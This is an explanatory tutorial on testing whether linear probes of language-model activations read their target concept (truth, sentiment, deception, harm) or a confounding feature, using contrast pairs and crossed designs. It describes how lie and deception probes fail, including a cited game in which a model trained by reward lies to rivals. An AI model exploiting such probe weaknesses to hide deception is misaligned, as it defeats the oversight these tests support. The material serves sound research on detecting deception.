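# Testing What a Probe Direction Captures with Contrast Examples of Opposed Sentiment

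## What a probe is and what contrast examples test

A probe is a small classifier that detects a concept, such as truth or sentiment, from the numbers a language model computes while it processes a text. Researchers usually train a probe on labelled examples, check its accuracy on more examples of the same kind, and then call it a "truth probe" or a "sentiment probe", but that name can be wrong. For example, a probe might give a high score to "The delightful city of Paris is in France" and a low score to "The dreary city of Paris is in Chile". The first sentence is true and cheerful and the second is false and gloomy, so the two scores don't show whether the probe detects truth or tone. If truth and cheerfulness went together throughout the training data, testing on more examples of the same kind wouldn't show this either. Contrast examples, such as a cheerful false sentence and a gloomy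 true one, can show which of the two the probe detects.

| Sentence | Score if the probe reads truth | Score if the probe reads tone |
|---|---|---|
| The delightful city of Paris is in France | high | high |
| The dreary city of Paris is in Chile | low | low |
| The delightful city of Paris is in Chile | low | high |
| The dreary city of Paris is in France | high | low |

The probe here is meant to detect truth, which is the target concept. Tone is a confounding feature because it was correlated with truth in the training data and could also explain the probe's scores. The last two rows are conflict cases, where tone and truth point to opposite answers. A test set that contains all four combinations of truth and tone has a crossed design.

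### Activations, probes and directions

A language model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position it computes a vector, typically thousands of numbers long, called an activation. Someone who builds a probe has to choose which activation to read. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used plain statements of the form "The city of X is in Y" and read the activation over the full stop at the end. They chose the full stop because it was among the few places where copying activations from a run on a true statement into a run on a false one pushed the model's output from "FALSE" towards "TRUE".

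A linear probe turns an activation x into a score by projecting it onto one direction and adding a constant:

score(x) = θ · x + b

The dot means multiplying each number in x by the matching number in θ and adding the results. The vector θ is the direction that researchers take to represent the concept. The constant b only shifts all scores up or down by the same amount. Researchers use such a simple classifier because of the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models tend to represent properties of their input as directions in activation space.

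Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced these probes as a general tool, at first for networks that classify images. They compared a probe to a thermometer because it has its own trainable parts but doesn't change the network it measures. They also described a probe as a test of whether information about some factor is present in a given part of the model. The phrase "truth probe" suggests a much stronger result. The activations also contain information about tone, and a classifier in training will use whatever separates the labels.

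### Three ways to fit a direction

The simplest method takes the average activation of the true examples and subtracts the average activation of the false ones:

θ = m(true) − m(false)

This is the difference of class means. Logistic regression instead converts the score into a probability, p(x) = σ(θ · x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training then looks for the θ and b that minimise the average of

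−[ y log p(x) + (1 − y) log(1 − p(x)) ]

where y is 1 for a true example and 0 for a false one. The penalty is small when the probe gives the right label a high probability and grows without limit as the probe becomes confidently wrong.

These two methods can disagree even on clean data. Marks and Tegmark describe a case in which a model represents truth along one direction and an unrelated feature along another that is not orthogonal to it. Logistic regression tilts its direction away from the truth direction to cancel the interference. The difference of means still follows the truth direction, because the unrelated feature has the same average in both classes and cancels in the subtraction.

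A confounding feature is one that does not average out. Suppose, for simplicity, that truth adds a vector t to the activation and cheerfulness adds a vector s. If 90 percent of the true training examples and 10 percent of the false ones are cheerful, the difference of means is t + 0.8s. If truth and cheerfulness always coincide, it is t + s, and more data of the same kind will not shrink the second term.

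The third method uses pairs of texts. Subtracting one text's activation from the other's, dᵢ = xᵢ⁺ − xᵢ⁻, removes everything the two texts share. The first principal component of these differences is the unit vector v along which they vary most, that is, the v that maximises the sum of (v · dᵢ)² after the average difference is subtracted from each dᵢ. *Representation Engineering* (2023), which used the method to look for honesty, morality and many other concepts, calls this vector the "reading vector" and reports that 5 to 128 texts usually suffice. If every difference pointed the same way, subtracting the average would remove the concept too, so for concepts like honesty the paper flips the sign of every second difference before running the analysis.

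For sentiment, at least in one small model, the choice of method matters rather little. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) fitted several directions to the activations of positive and negative adjectives in GPT2-small. They then measured the cosine similarity between the directions, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The difference of means and logistic regression had a similarity of 0.991. The first principal component of the unpaired activations had a similarity of 0.946 with the difference of means. A random direction scored below 0.03 against all of them. Tigges and colleagues infer that the methods all approximate a single direction, which seems right. This agreement doesn't show that the direction represents sentiment, because every method was fitted to the same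 adjectives, and a confounding feature in that data would pull all of them the same way.

### Pairs that find a direction, sets that test one

A contrast pair is two texts that differ in one chosen respect and are otherwise as alike as possible. Researchers use such pairs for two quite different purposes, which are easy to confuse because they share the same vocabulary.

Contrast pairs can serve as training data for finding a direction, for example by taking the principal component of the pair differences. The pairs may not need labels for this, but the direction will reflect anything that differs systematically between the two halves, not only the target concept. Contrast pairs can also test a direction that has already been fitted. Pairs used this way form a contrast set, which needs labels and must not have been used to train the probe.

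A high score on held-out contrast pairs does not show that a probe reads the concept, because those pairs share the confounding feature of the pairs used to fit it. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) reports that several published probes were trained on data in which the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation, is enough to predict whether the answer is honest. In some of that data, the prompt is the only difference between the honest and dishonest examples. A probe that detects only the instruction to lie would classify every held-out pair correctly.

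### Contrast-consistent search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* introduced the best-known method of the first kind, contrast-consistent search (CCS). Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) wanted to recover what a model represents as true without human labels, for use when models answer questions that people cannot check. They reasoned that truth has a logical structure few other features share, because exactly one of a clear-cut statement and its negation is true.

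The procedure starts from a list of yes-no questions, such as "Are cats mammals?". Each question yields a contrast pair, one text that ends in "Yes" and one that ends in "No". The model processes both, and CCS takes an activation from each, x⁺ for the "Yes" text and x⁻ for the "No" text.

These two activations differ because the texts end in different words and because one text is true and the other false. Only the second difference is of interest, but the first is large and would be trivially easy to find. CCS therefore normalises the activations by subtracting the average of all "Yes" activations from each x⁺ and the average of all "No" activations from each x⁻. If "Yes" is the right answer about half the time, these averages contain the effect of the word and hardly any effect of truth, so subtracting them removes the effect of the word and keeps nearly all of the effect of truth.

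A linear probe with a σ on top then maps each normalised activation to a probability that the text is true, p⁺ for the "Yes" half and p⁻ for the "No" half. Training minimises the sum of two terms, averaged over all pairs:

consistency = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

confidence = [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. This term is not enough alone, because a probe that outputs 0.5 for every statement satisfies it perfectly. The confidence term rules out that solution because it is small only when at least one of the two probabilities is close to zero. It is not enough alone either, because a probe that outputs 0 for every statement would satisfy it.

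| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency | Confidence | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

After training, CCS answers a question by averaging p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. A probe that labels every true statement false and every false statement true has exactly the same loss as the correct probe, so CCS finds an axis but does not determine which end corresponds to true. Burns and colleagues sidestepped this in their evaluation by using whichever of the two labellings gave the higher accuracy.

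Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS reached 71.2 percent accuracy, compared with 67.2 percent for asking the model directly (with its answers balanced between the two options) and 83.7 percent for logistic regression with labels. In one model, UnifiedQA, a prefix full of wrong answers cut the accuracy of direct questioning from 80.4 to 70.9 percent but did not reduce that of CCS. The first principal component of the normalised pair differences reached 70.1 percent, about a point below CCS.

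That last result hints at what the loss favours. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) tested the two terms separately on Llama-2-7b. On film reviews, accuracy was 87 percent with the full method, 81 percent with the confidence term alone and 60 percent with the consistency term alone. If the confidence term served only to block the 0.5 solution, blocking that solution in other ways should have restored the accuracy. Schouten and Bloem tried two other ways together and got 58 percent. They argue that probabilities near 0 or 1 require large projections, so the confidence term favours directions along which the activations vary a lot. On datasets where truth is not such a direction, the result depended on the probe's random starting values. On one set of sentence pairs, accuracy averaged 71 percent across starting values, with a standard deviation of 14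 points.

So CCS picks out a feature that flips between the two halves of a pair and varies strongly. Truth fits that description, but so does agreement with a person whose opinion the question quotes, because if that person says "Yes", the "Yes" half agrees and the "No" half does not. The loss does not distinguish between them, and a later proof showed that arbitrary features can reach its minimum.

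### What "adversarial" means here

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) describes contrast sets, which people write by changing inputs slightly so that the correct answer changes. They do this without looking at any model's output, since otherwise the test would become skewed towards one model's quirks. The paper calls contrast sets almost the methodological opposite of adversarial examples, which in most of machine learning are inputs altered so that a particular model changes its answer although the correct answer stays the same.

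Contrast examples test whether a probe reads a confounding feature instead of the one it is meant to detect. They are "adversarial" in the sense that a probe reading the confounding feature would get them wrong. For example, "The dreary city of Paris is in France" is true but negative in tone, so a probe that reads tone would label it false. A probe that reads truth should easily classify it correctly. Writing this sentence requires only a guess that the probe may read tone, without access to the probe or a search for the sentence that fools it most.

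Contrast examples test only the guess they were built to check. Gardner and colleagues say their own contrast sets have "only negative predictive power", meaning that a classifier that fails has drawn its boundary in the wrong place, but the boundary could still be wrong elsewhere if the classifier passes.

### AUROC

Most results on probes are reported as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Suppose a truth probe gives three true statements the scores 2.1, 1.4 and 0.3, and three false ones the scores 0.8, −0.5 and −1.2. The true statement has the higher score in eight of the nine possible true-false pairs (the exception is 0.3 against 0.8), so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A tie counts as half. The constant b doesn't affect the AUROC, because adding the same amount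 to every score doesn't change the ranking.

An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and 0 means that the probe scores every false statement above every true one. For the four Paris sentences, a probe that responds only to tone has an AUROC for truth of 1 on the first two rows, 0 on the last two, and 0.5 on all four together.

People often misread AUROC values near 0, which mean that a probe ranks examples almost perfectly in reverse. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses a game in which a prompt gives a language model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should report it truthfully to an ally and report the opposite to a rival. In conversations with allies, the true bit and the answer the game prescribes are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations could learn either one. On one model, trained by reward until it lied on every rival trial in the evaluation, such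 a probe had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit in rival conversations. This score doesn't show that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it, because a probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations. That second probe also had about twice as many training examples, and the prompt states the bit outright, so its success shows only that the information was still there to read. The 0.006 suggests that the first probe followed the prescribed answer, or something close to it.

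The inversion did not occur with two other models in the same game, which gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was. The ally-trained probe scored 0.815 and 0.969 on these models. The labels show that two readings are possible, but we have to measure which one a given probe has learned.

CCS does not determine the sign of its direction, so the evaluator has to choose it. If the evaluator picks whichever sign scores higher on the test data, the AUROC can never drop below 0.5, and an inverted probe will look like a good one. The evaluator has to set the sign using ordinary examples before scoring the conflict cases.

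### From edited film reviews to lie detectors

Linguists have long compared minimal pairs, words that differ in a single sound, and researchers were testing language software on nearly identical sentences before probes existed. The current form of this testing dates from around 2020. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to reverse the sentiment of film reviews with as few changes as possible. A simple linear classifier trained on 1,700 original reviews got 80 percent of the originals right but only 51 percent of the edited ones, where guessing gives 50. It relied partly on words like "horror" and "romantic", which describe a film's genre and which the editors had no reason to change. The accuracy of BERT, a pretrained language model, dropped much less, from 87.4 to 82.2 percent. Kaushik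 and colleagues used the edited reviews for training as well as testing, and the linear classifier then got 83.7 percent of the originals and 87.3 percent of the edited reviews right.

Gardner and colleagues turned the testing half into a general method and had experts write contrast sets for ten datasets. BERT's accuracy fell from 93.8 percent on the original film reviews to 84.2 percent on the edited ones. People scored 94.3 and 93.9 percent on the same two sets, so the edited reviews were not simply harder to judge.

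Those classifiers mapped text to labels. From 2022, with CCS, the same worry applied to probes of a language model's internal activations. A year later, Marks and Tegmark observed that earlier truth probes failed on sentences containing "not", and suspected that the probes had found features that merely correlate with truth. One such feature could be the probability of the text. For LLaMA-2-70B, the truth of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" correlated with their log probability at 0.85. With "not" inserted, the correlation was −0.63, since the model gives "France" a high probability after "The city of Paris is not in" just as it does without the "not". These ordinary negated sentences are therefore conflict cases for any probe that tracks probability.

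Studies from 2026 created these conflicts deliberately, and probes mostly did badly on them. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, ran CCS, the principal component method and several alternatives on politicians' statements that had both a truth label and an unrelated label for political leaning. Even when the prompt asked about truth, nearly every method's answers matched the leaning label better than the truth label. Von Klinski and colleagues built three test sets in which truth conflicts with a suspected confounding feature. In one, the model must put the answer to "What is 7+6?" in square brackets, and the probe is given either "(13)", which is right but breaks the instruction, or "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. They tried eight published truth, deception and lie probes, and each failed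 at least one of the three tests.

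## List what the probe might be reading instead

A probe that reads the wrong feature can still score well on held-out data of the same kind, as the Paris sentences showed. A simplified model with only two features shows how high the score can be.

### Two features in one activation

Let t be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let s be +1 for a cheerful statement and −1 for a gloomy one. Suppose that the activation is

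x = t·u + s·v

where u and v are fixed vectors at right angles to each other, u for truth and v for tone. Half the statements are true, half are cheerful, and the correlation between t and s is r. The two then agree in a share (1 + r)/2 of the examples.

Among true statements s averages r, so the average activation is u + r·v. Among false statements it is −u − r·v. The difference of means is therefore 2(u + r·v), and since the factor of 2 doesn't affect any ranking, we can take θ = u + r·v. Because u · v = 0, the score of an example is

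θ · x = t|u|² + r·s|v|²

If |u| = 1, |v| = 2 and r = 0.9, tone moves the activation twice as far as truth does, and the score becomes t + 3.6s.

| Statement | Share of the data | Score | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and cheerful | 47.5% | 4.6 | right |
| False and gloomy | 47.5% | −4.6 | right |
| True and gloomy | 2.5% | −2.6 | wrong |
| False and cheerful | 2.5% | 2.6 | wrong |

This probe classifies 95 percent of the data correctly but gets every conflict case wrong. Its AUROC is 0.9975, so most people would conclude that it is an excellent truth probe. Testing it on new data from the same source would give the same figures. Truth is still perfectly readable in this model, since a probe that projected onto u alone would make no mistakes.

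The probe fails on conflict cases whenever r|v|² is larger than |u|², which with these lengths means any correlation above 0.25. At r = 0.3 the probe would be only 65 percent accurate and somebody would investigate, but at r = 0.9 the remaining errors look like ordinary noise. The misclassified examples are therefore worth reading. In the model above, they are all conflict cases, and a few dozen true statements with negative sentiment among them would suggest testing whether the probe reads sentiment.

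If r = 1, there are no such errors to examine. Every activation is either u + v or −(u + v), so any direction with a positive projection onto u + v, including u alone and v alone, classifies all of them correctly. Jayabahu found a similar case in the game with allies and rivals, where Llama-3.1-8B received system prompts that told it, in various wordings, to deceive rivals. Jayabahu fitted one probe to ally conversations under a reference prompt and froze it, and refitted another to ally conversations under each new prompt. Under one of these prompts, both probes classified every held-out ally conversation correctly. On the same rival conversations, the frozen probe had an AUROC of 0.986 for the true bit and the refitted one had 0.080.

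### Why a better fitting method may not help

Logistic regression would do better than the difference of means in the example with r = 0.9. It penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so even rare conflict cases push its direction towards u. With no noise and enough training, its direction would reach u.

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe can use a confounding feature even when the target alone would give 100 percent accuracy. Their proof concerns the max-margin classifier, which puts its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. Logistic regression approaches the same solution if a flat boundary can separate the training data and training continues for long enough.

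Suppose a clean probe uses only the target. Its margin depends entirely on the few training examples nearest to the boundary. If tone happens to point to the right answer on those examples, giving it a small weight moves all of them away from the boundary. Some other examples may move closer, but they started farther away, so a small enough weight still leaves them outside the original margin. The margin gets wider, so the clean probe was not the max-margin classifier.

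In a small example, each statement has two coordinates, truth first and tone second. The true statements lie at (1, 1) and (3, −1), and the false ones at (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). A probe that uses only the first coordinate classifies all four correctly, with the nearest examples at a distance of 1 from the boundary. A probe that weights both coordinates equally also classifies all four correctly, but every example is about 1.41 from the boundary. Max-margin training therefore produces the second probe, although tone adds nothing to its accuracy. That probe would classify a new true statement at (1, −2) as false, because the statement is only weakly represented as true and is very gloomy.

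So the outcome depends on which training examples are hard. If conflict cases are among the hardest, the argument doesn't apply. Kumar and colleagues also assume that the target and the confounding feature occupy separate dimensions, which helps the probe but is rarely true of real activations.

Their experiments suggest that the problem is common in practice. They took classifiers that did not use a certain concept and applied a standard method for removing it, which repeatedly trains a probe for the concept and erases the probe's direction from the activations. If the probes had read only the concept, the classifiers should have kept working. One classifier detected whether a sentence contradicts another, and the concept removed was the presence of words like "no" and "never". The classifier fell to random guessing at every level of correlation they tried between the concept and the task,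 except zero. Erasing enough directions will eventually ruin any classifier, but the procedure did much less harm at zero correlation, so the number of directions erased probably doesn't fully explain the damage.

Kumar and colleagues propose a "spuriousness score" for measuring the problem:

ψ = |1 − A/A*|

A is the probe's accuracy on the conflict cases, and A* is the accuracy of a clean probe on the same cases. The clean probe is trained only on examples that share one value of the confounding feature, such as cheerful statements. The comparison is useful because conflict cases may simply be harder. A probe with 70 percent accuracy does poorly compared with a clean probe at 95 percent (ψ = 0.26), but nearly as well as one at 72 percent (ψ = 0.03).

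### Many directions with similar accuracy

In the two-feature model, u and v are at right angles and both give good probes. Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, looked for this situation in real activations. He ran CCS repeatedly, each time requiring the new direction to be at right angles to all earlier ones. Average accuracy declined only slightly over 20 rounds. The decline was especially small on UnifiedQA, a model trained to answer questions, where removing the first direction reduced accuracy from 92 to 91 percent.

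Roger also measured untrained probes with random directions, which averaged 75 percent accuracy on some easy datasets. Choosing the better-scoring sign for each probe accounts for part of this, but 75 percent is still far above chance. Roger concludes that researchers should compare CCS with random probes rather than with chance.

Burns, who introduced CCS with his colleagues, accepted most of this in a comment under Roger's post, but noted that going from 75 to 95 percent still removes four fifths of the errors. His main objection was that 20 directions need not be 20 different features. If the true and false texts form two well-separated clusters in a space with thousands of dimensions, many boundaries will pass between them, and all of them may sort the texts the same way. As an extreme case, suppose every true text had the activation (1, 1, …, 1) and every false one had (−1, −1, …, −1).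 Each coordinate would then be a perfect probe at right angles to all the others.

Another of Roger's results fits this reading. When he removed the difference of means from the activations, the accuracy of both CCS and logistic regression fell to about 50 percent. In the two-feature model with r = 1, removing u + v also leaves nothing for a probe to use, although truth and tone are separate features. Burns took the drop as a sign that there is just one truth-like feature, which seems too quick because the accuracies are consistent with either account. To decide between the accounts, someone would have to run the 20 probes on texts where suspected features conflict and see whether the probes still give the same outputs.

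### A probe trained without the concept

In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) tested how well a probe can perform using only correlated features. They used ResNet50, an image classifier, and 148 concepts such as "horse" and "car". For each concept, they trained an ordinary probe on 50 images with the object and 50 without it. They then collected 50 other images that the probe wrongly classified as containing the object, and trained a second probe to separate these false positives from ordinary images without the object. The second "horse" probe was therefore not trained on any images of horses.

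On held-out images of the real concept, the ordinary probes averaged 81 percent accuracy and the deliberately wrong ones 74 percent. The two directions for a concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the directions for "sink" and "toilet", two objects often found in the same room.

The similarity figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the first probe selected the images used to train the second. Some false positives may also share real parts of the concept, as a cow does with a horse. The accuracy figure is harder to dismiss. Guessing would give 50 percent, and probes trained without any examples of the object achieved more than three quarters of ordinary probes' improvement over that baseline.

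Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also replaced the backgrounds of the test images with random ones. Accuracy dropped from 83 to 55 percent for logistic regression and from 80 to 54 percent for the difference of means. Random backgrounds probably make the objects harder for any probe to recognise, but a third kind of probe, trained to respond to the part of the image that contains the object, dropped only from 63 to 59 percent, going from the least accurate of the three to the most accurate.

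They also explain why extra data did little to improve the difference of means. If 99 of 100 positive examples share a background feature, the one exception barely changes the average. Logistic regression can respond to a single exception, and its accuracy rose with more examples.

### A working list

The score on ordinary data doesn't reveal the confounding feature, so researchers have to guess it. The table lists common candidates, with one conflict case for each. The probe is meant to detect truth in every row except the one on topic words, where it is meant to detect harmful requests.

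| Confounding feature | Example | Correct answer | Answer if the probe reads the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Smallpox killed millions of children. | true | false |
| Likelihood of the text | Humans use only ten percent of their brains. | false | true |
| Polarity | Paris is not in Chile. | true | false |
| Obedience to an instruction | "Thirteen", when asked for 7 + 6 in French | true | false |
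| A character's opinion | 7 × 6 = 42, said by a character who believes it is 13 | true | false |
| Topic words | How do I kill a Python process? | harmless | harmful |
| Final tokens | Paris is in Chile. That's right! | false | true |
| Combination of two features | Botanically, bananas are berries. | true | false, if it reads "true and commonly believed" |

Likelihood and obedience correlate with truth partly because of how developers train models. Von Klinski and colleagues note that training a model for honesty makes true statements more probable than false ones. It also means that a model goes against its training when it lies, so a probe may learn to detect anything that goes against training.

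A model's obedience is easy to confuse with its character's opinion, because a model playing a flat-earther is also following an instruction. Von Klinski and colleagues separate the two with a system prompt about a character who privately holds a false belief, such as "Nora believes 7×6=13", and who may or may not say so in public. Both the true and the false answer then comply with the prompt, but only the false one matches Nora's belief.

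*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) gives evidence that a probe can read topic words. It traced the scores of several probes back to features in earlier layers of a model. For a toxicity probe, it reports that a small set of word-level features from the early layers, some for derogatory terms, largely explains the probe's confidence. The same analysis produced only weak and noisy signals for sentiment, so it can't yet replace contrast examples for testing sentiment probes.

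Final tokens matter because most probes read the activation at the end of the text, where the model is preparing to predict the next word. In Roger's experiments with GPT-J, adding "That's right!" or "Mark for this question:" after the answer greatly reduced the accuracy of CCS at the last layer, but adding only a full stop did not. Logistic regression kept its accuracy with the same additions, and CCS did better eight layers earlier, so the information about truth was still available.

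Combinations of properties are the hardest entries to anticipate. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) list properties that a probe could have tracked instead of truth and done almost as well on the data they used, such as "true and contains no negation", "true and can be easily verified online" and "believed by person X". They argue that better data can exclude some of these properties but never all, because a labelled dataset needs statements whose truth is beyond dispute. This requirement excludes "France is hexagonal" and leaves mostly statements that people agree on and can look up.

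Some combinations can mislead a probe even if the second feature never varied in training. Let c be +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one, and suppose that the model represents truth along u and the product t·c along another vector w at right angles to u:

x = t·u + t·c·w

If all the training sentences are affirmative, c is always 1 and the difference of means points along u + w. The score on a negated sentence is then t(|u|² − |w|²). The probe still works on these sentences if w is shorter than u, gives no information if they are equally long, and gives the wrong sign if w is longer.

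Whether models represent such products is disputed. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that probes could read them from Llama-2-13B even for pairs of features with no obvious connection, such as whether a sentence begins with "Alice:" and whether it contains "not". One commenter tried to repeat this with "Alice:" and the sentiment of product reviews. Probes for each feature alone reached over 90 percent accuracy, but probes for the combination reached at most 75 percent, which a probe can get by detecting whether either feature is present. Rohin Shah, whose earlier claim had prompted the experiments, replied that models represent basic features more strongly than derived ones. If so, w in the formula above would be shorter than u, and the probe would be less confident on negated sentences but still correct.

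The list is only a starting point, since the likely alternatives depend on what the probe is meant to detect. A deception probe, for example, might be detecting false speech that isn't meant to deceive anyone. *Position* (2026), a critique of research on misaligned AI, describes tests on texts that look deceptive but are honest. In these tests, published deception probes often gave false alarms on harmless sarcasm and recitation.

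### Which feature to test first

In the two-feature model, tone overrides truth when r|v|² is larger than |u|², so the most urgent candidates are features that correlate strongly with the target and also move the activations a long way. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) draws a similar distinction between how well a feature predicts the label ("predictivity") and how easily a network can pick it up ("availability"). In its experiments, networks relied on available features more than their predictivity justified, and sometimes preferred them to more predictive ones. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measured higher availability for a misleading feature when it correlated more strongly with the label, so the two properties are linked. These experiments trained whole networks, so they are only a rough guide for a linear probe.

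You can estimate both quantities before writing any contrast pairs. For r, you can label a few hundred training examples for the suspected feature and count how often it agrees with the target. If both labels are evenly split and they agree in 180 of 200 examples, r is 2 × 0.9 − 1 = 0.8. For |v|, you can take examples with the same target label and halve the distance between the average activation of those with the feature and the average of those without it. Swapping the roles of the feature and the target gives |u|. Noise inflates these lengths when there are few examples, so it helps to compare them with the distance between the average activations of two random halves of one group.

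A feature with r = 1 should come first in the list. No training example counts against it, and for the same reason the training data can't be used to estimate |v|. Any prompt or template that appears with only one of the two labels belongs in this group.

A quicker check is to predict the label from the suspected feature alone, for example from the log probability of the text, its last word or the system prompt. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) did this for probes that detect harmful requests. The probes had over 98 percent accuracy on held-out data of the same kind. A simple classifier that only counted words and short phrases, with no access to a language model, reached between 84 and 100 percent, and mostly over 95. This shows that the probes could have reached most of their accuracy from wording alone, though not that they did. In a further test, Wang and colleagues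 turned requests like "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread", and the probes still classified most of them as harmful.

The order can change with the probe's intended use. Sentiment may be a minor concern for a lie detector used only on answers to arithmetic questions. Obedience matters a great deal if users can write their own instructions. A feature that is constant in the training data but will vary in use is also worth testing, because of the combinations described above.

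One test is rarely enough. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* warns that when there are several misleading features, its measure can miss one that the network learns later than another. A probe may likewise have a large weight on tone and a smaller one on likelihood, so the rest of the list still needs checking even if a retrained probe no longer responds to tone.

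## Write pairs with strongly opposed sentiment

How to write pairs that separate sentiment from other features depends on what the probe is meant to detect. For a truth, harm or honesty probe, sentiment is the possible confound, so the texts in each pair should differ in tone but not in the target concept. For a sentiment probe, the possible confounds are simpler features, such as the presence of the word "wonderful", so both texts should contain the same key words but express opposite opinions.

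### When sentiment is the confounding feature

Truth and tone can easily be correlated in real text. *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models* (2026) compared how several models responded to true and false news headlines, and found more fear, anger and overall negativity for the false ones. Perhaps people who invent headlines write more alarming ones. Whatever the reason, a probe trained on such headlines could learn tone instead of truth.

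A crossed design separates the two. It should use facts that the model knows, since a wrong score might otherwise only mean that the model never learned the fact. Von Klinski and colleagues checked the model's knowledge by sampling five answers to each question under a plain assistant prompt, and they discarded questions where the answers disagreed with the facts.

The next step is to arrange the facts so that no single word predicts whether a statement is true. For example, the Danube flows through Vienna and the Manzanares flows through Madrid. Swapping the cities gives two false statements, so each river and each city appears once in a true statement and once in a false one.

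Then add the tone, and put it before the words that decide the truth:

| | Warm | Grim |
|---|---|---|
| True | The glorious Danube flows through Vienna. | The revolting Danube flows through Vienna. |
| False | The glorious Danube flows through Madrid. | The revolting Danube flows through Madrid. |

Four more sentences use the Manzanares. Across all eight, tone is uncorrelated with truth. The warm and grim versions of each statement end in the same four words, where most probes read the activation.

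The adjective adds a claim of its own, so someone who is fond of the Danube may hesitate to call "The revolting Danube flows through Vienna" true. A second template avoids this by putting the mood in a separate sentence, as in "I had wonderful news today. The Danube flows through Vienna." and the same text with "dreadful news". This leaves the claim unchanged, but the activation may reflect the mood only weakly by the end of the second sentence. Using both templates makes sense because they have different weaknesses.

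Some facts are grim in themselves, such as "Smallpox killed millions of children". They are worth including because a probe might respond to terrible events but not to unpleasant adjectives. However, they can't form close pairs, because no pleasant statement differs from them only in tone.

Both examples in a pair also need the same surrounding context. Von Klinski and colleagues first collected true answers under an ordinary assistant prompt and false ones under prompts for characters such as a flat-earther, so the prompt alone predicted the label. They fixed this by also placing the true answers under the characters' prompts, as if the characters had given them.

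The same construction works for other targets. In the honesty row below, the speaker has lost the keys and somebody asks about them.

| Probe | Concept present, warm | Concept present, grim | Concept absent, warm | Concept absent, grim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | My wonderful neighbour has a new laptop. How can I secretly read her email? | My horrible neighbour has a new laptop. How can I secretly read her email? | My wonderful neighbour has a new laptop. How can I help her set up her email? | My horrible neighbour has a new laptop. How can I help her set up her email? |
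| Honesty | Lovely evening! Yes, I lost the keys. | Horrible evening! Yes, I lost the keys. | Lovely evening! No, I never had the keys. | Horrible evening! No, I never had the keys. |

All four cells are necessary. A probe that tracks tone would get every conflict case wrong, but so would a truth probe whose sign was accidentally flipped. The other two cells are needed to distinguish them, because the tone probe would get those right and the flipped truth probe would get them wrong.

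### When sentiment is the target

The sentiment label needs a definition before anyone writes pairs, because one sentence can contain two opinions. In "I loved it, but the critics hated it", the label depends on whose opinion counts. In the examples below, the label is the writer's own opinion of the film.

The most useful pairs contain exactly the same words in a different order. A classifier that only counts words gives both versions the same score, so it can't do better than chance on these pairs.

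| Type of edit | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | The film was brilliant, not tedious. | The film was tedious, not brilliant. |
| Reported opinion | I loved it, but the critics hated it. | I hated it, but the critics loved it. |
| Withdrawn verdict | I once called it awful, but it is wonderful. | I once called it wonderful, but it is awful. |
| Subject matter | A wonderful film about a dreadful marriage. | A dreadful film about a wonderful marriage. |
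| Sarcasm | The film began on time and the sound was perfect. What a wonderful evening. | The film began two hours late and had no sound. What a wonderful evening. |

Sarcasm can't work by reordering, so that pair keeps the final sentence identical and changes what came before it.

A probe that responds only to the first sentiment word could still pass three of these rows, because "brilliant", "loved" and "wonderful" each come first in the positive version. Only the withdrawn verdict breaks this pattern. Each pair therefore needs a second pair with the sentiment words in the opposite order, such as "The film was not tedious but brilliant" with "The film was not brilliant but tedious". A later section covers a related test, which inserts a stranger's verdict such as "Alice thinks it is positive".

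Real reviews offer more variety. Kaushik and colleagues sorted the edits that crowd workers made to film reviews into eight types, several of which keep the original words of praise. One worker changed a world that "is fantastic" to one that "is supposed to be fantastic". Another put quotation marks around "deep" and "realistic" to make them sarcastic. A third weakened "more and more intriguing" to "only slightly more intriguing". Workers also inserted or replaced modifiers, added phrases, shifted the perspective and changed the star rating.

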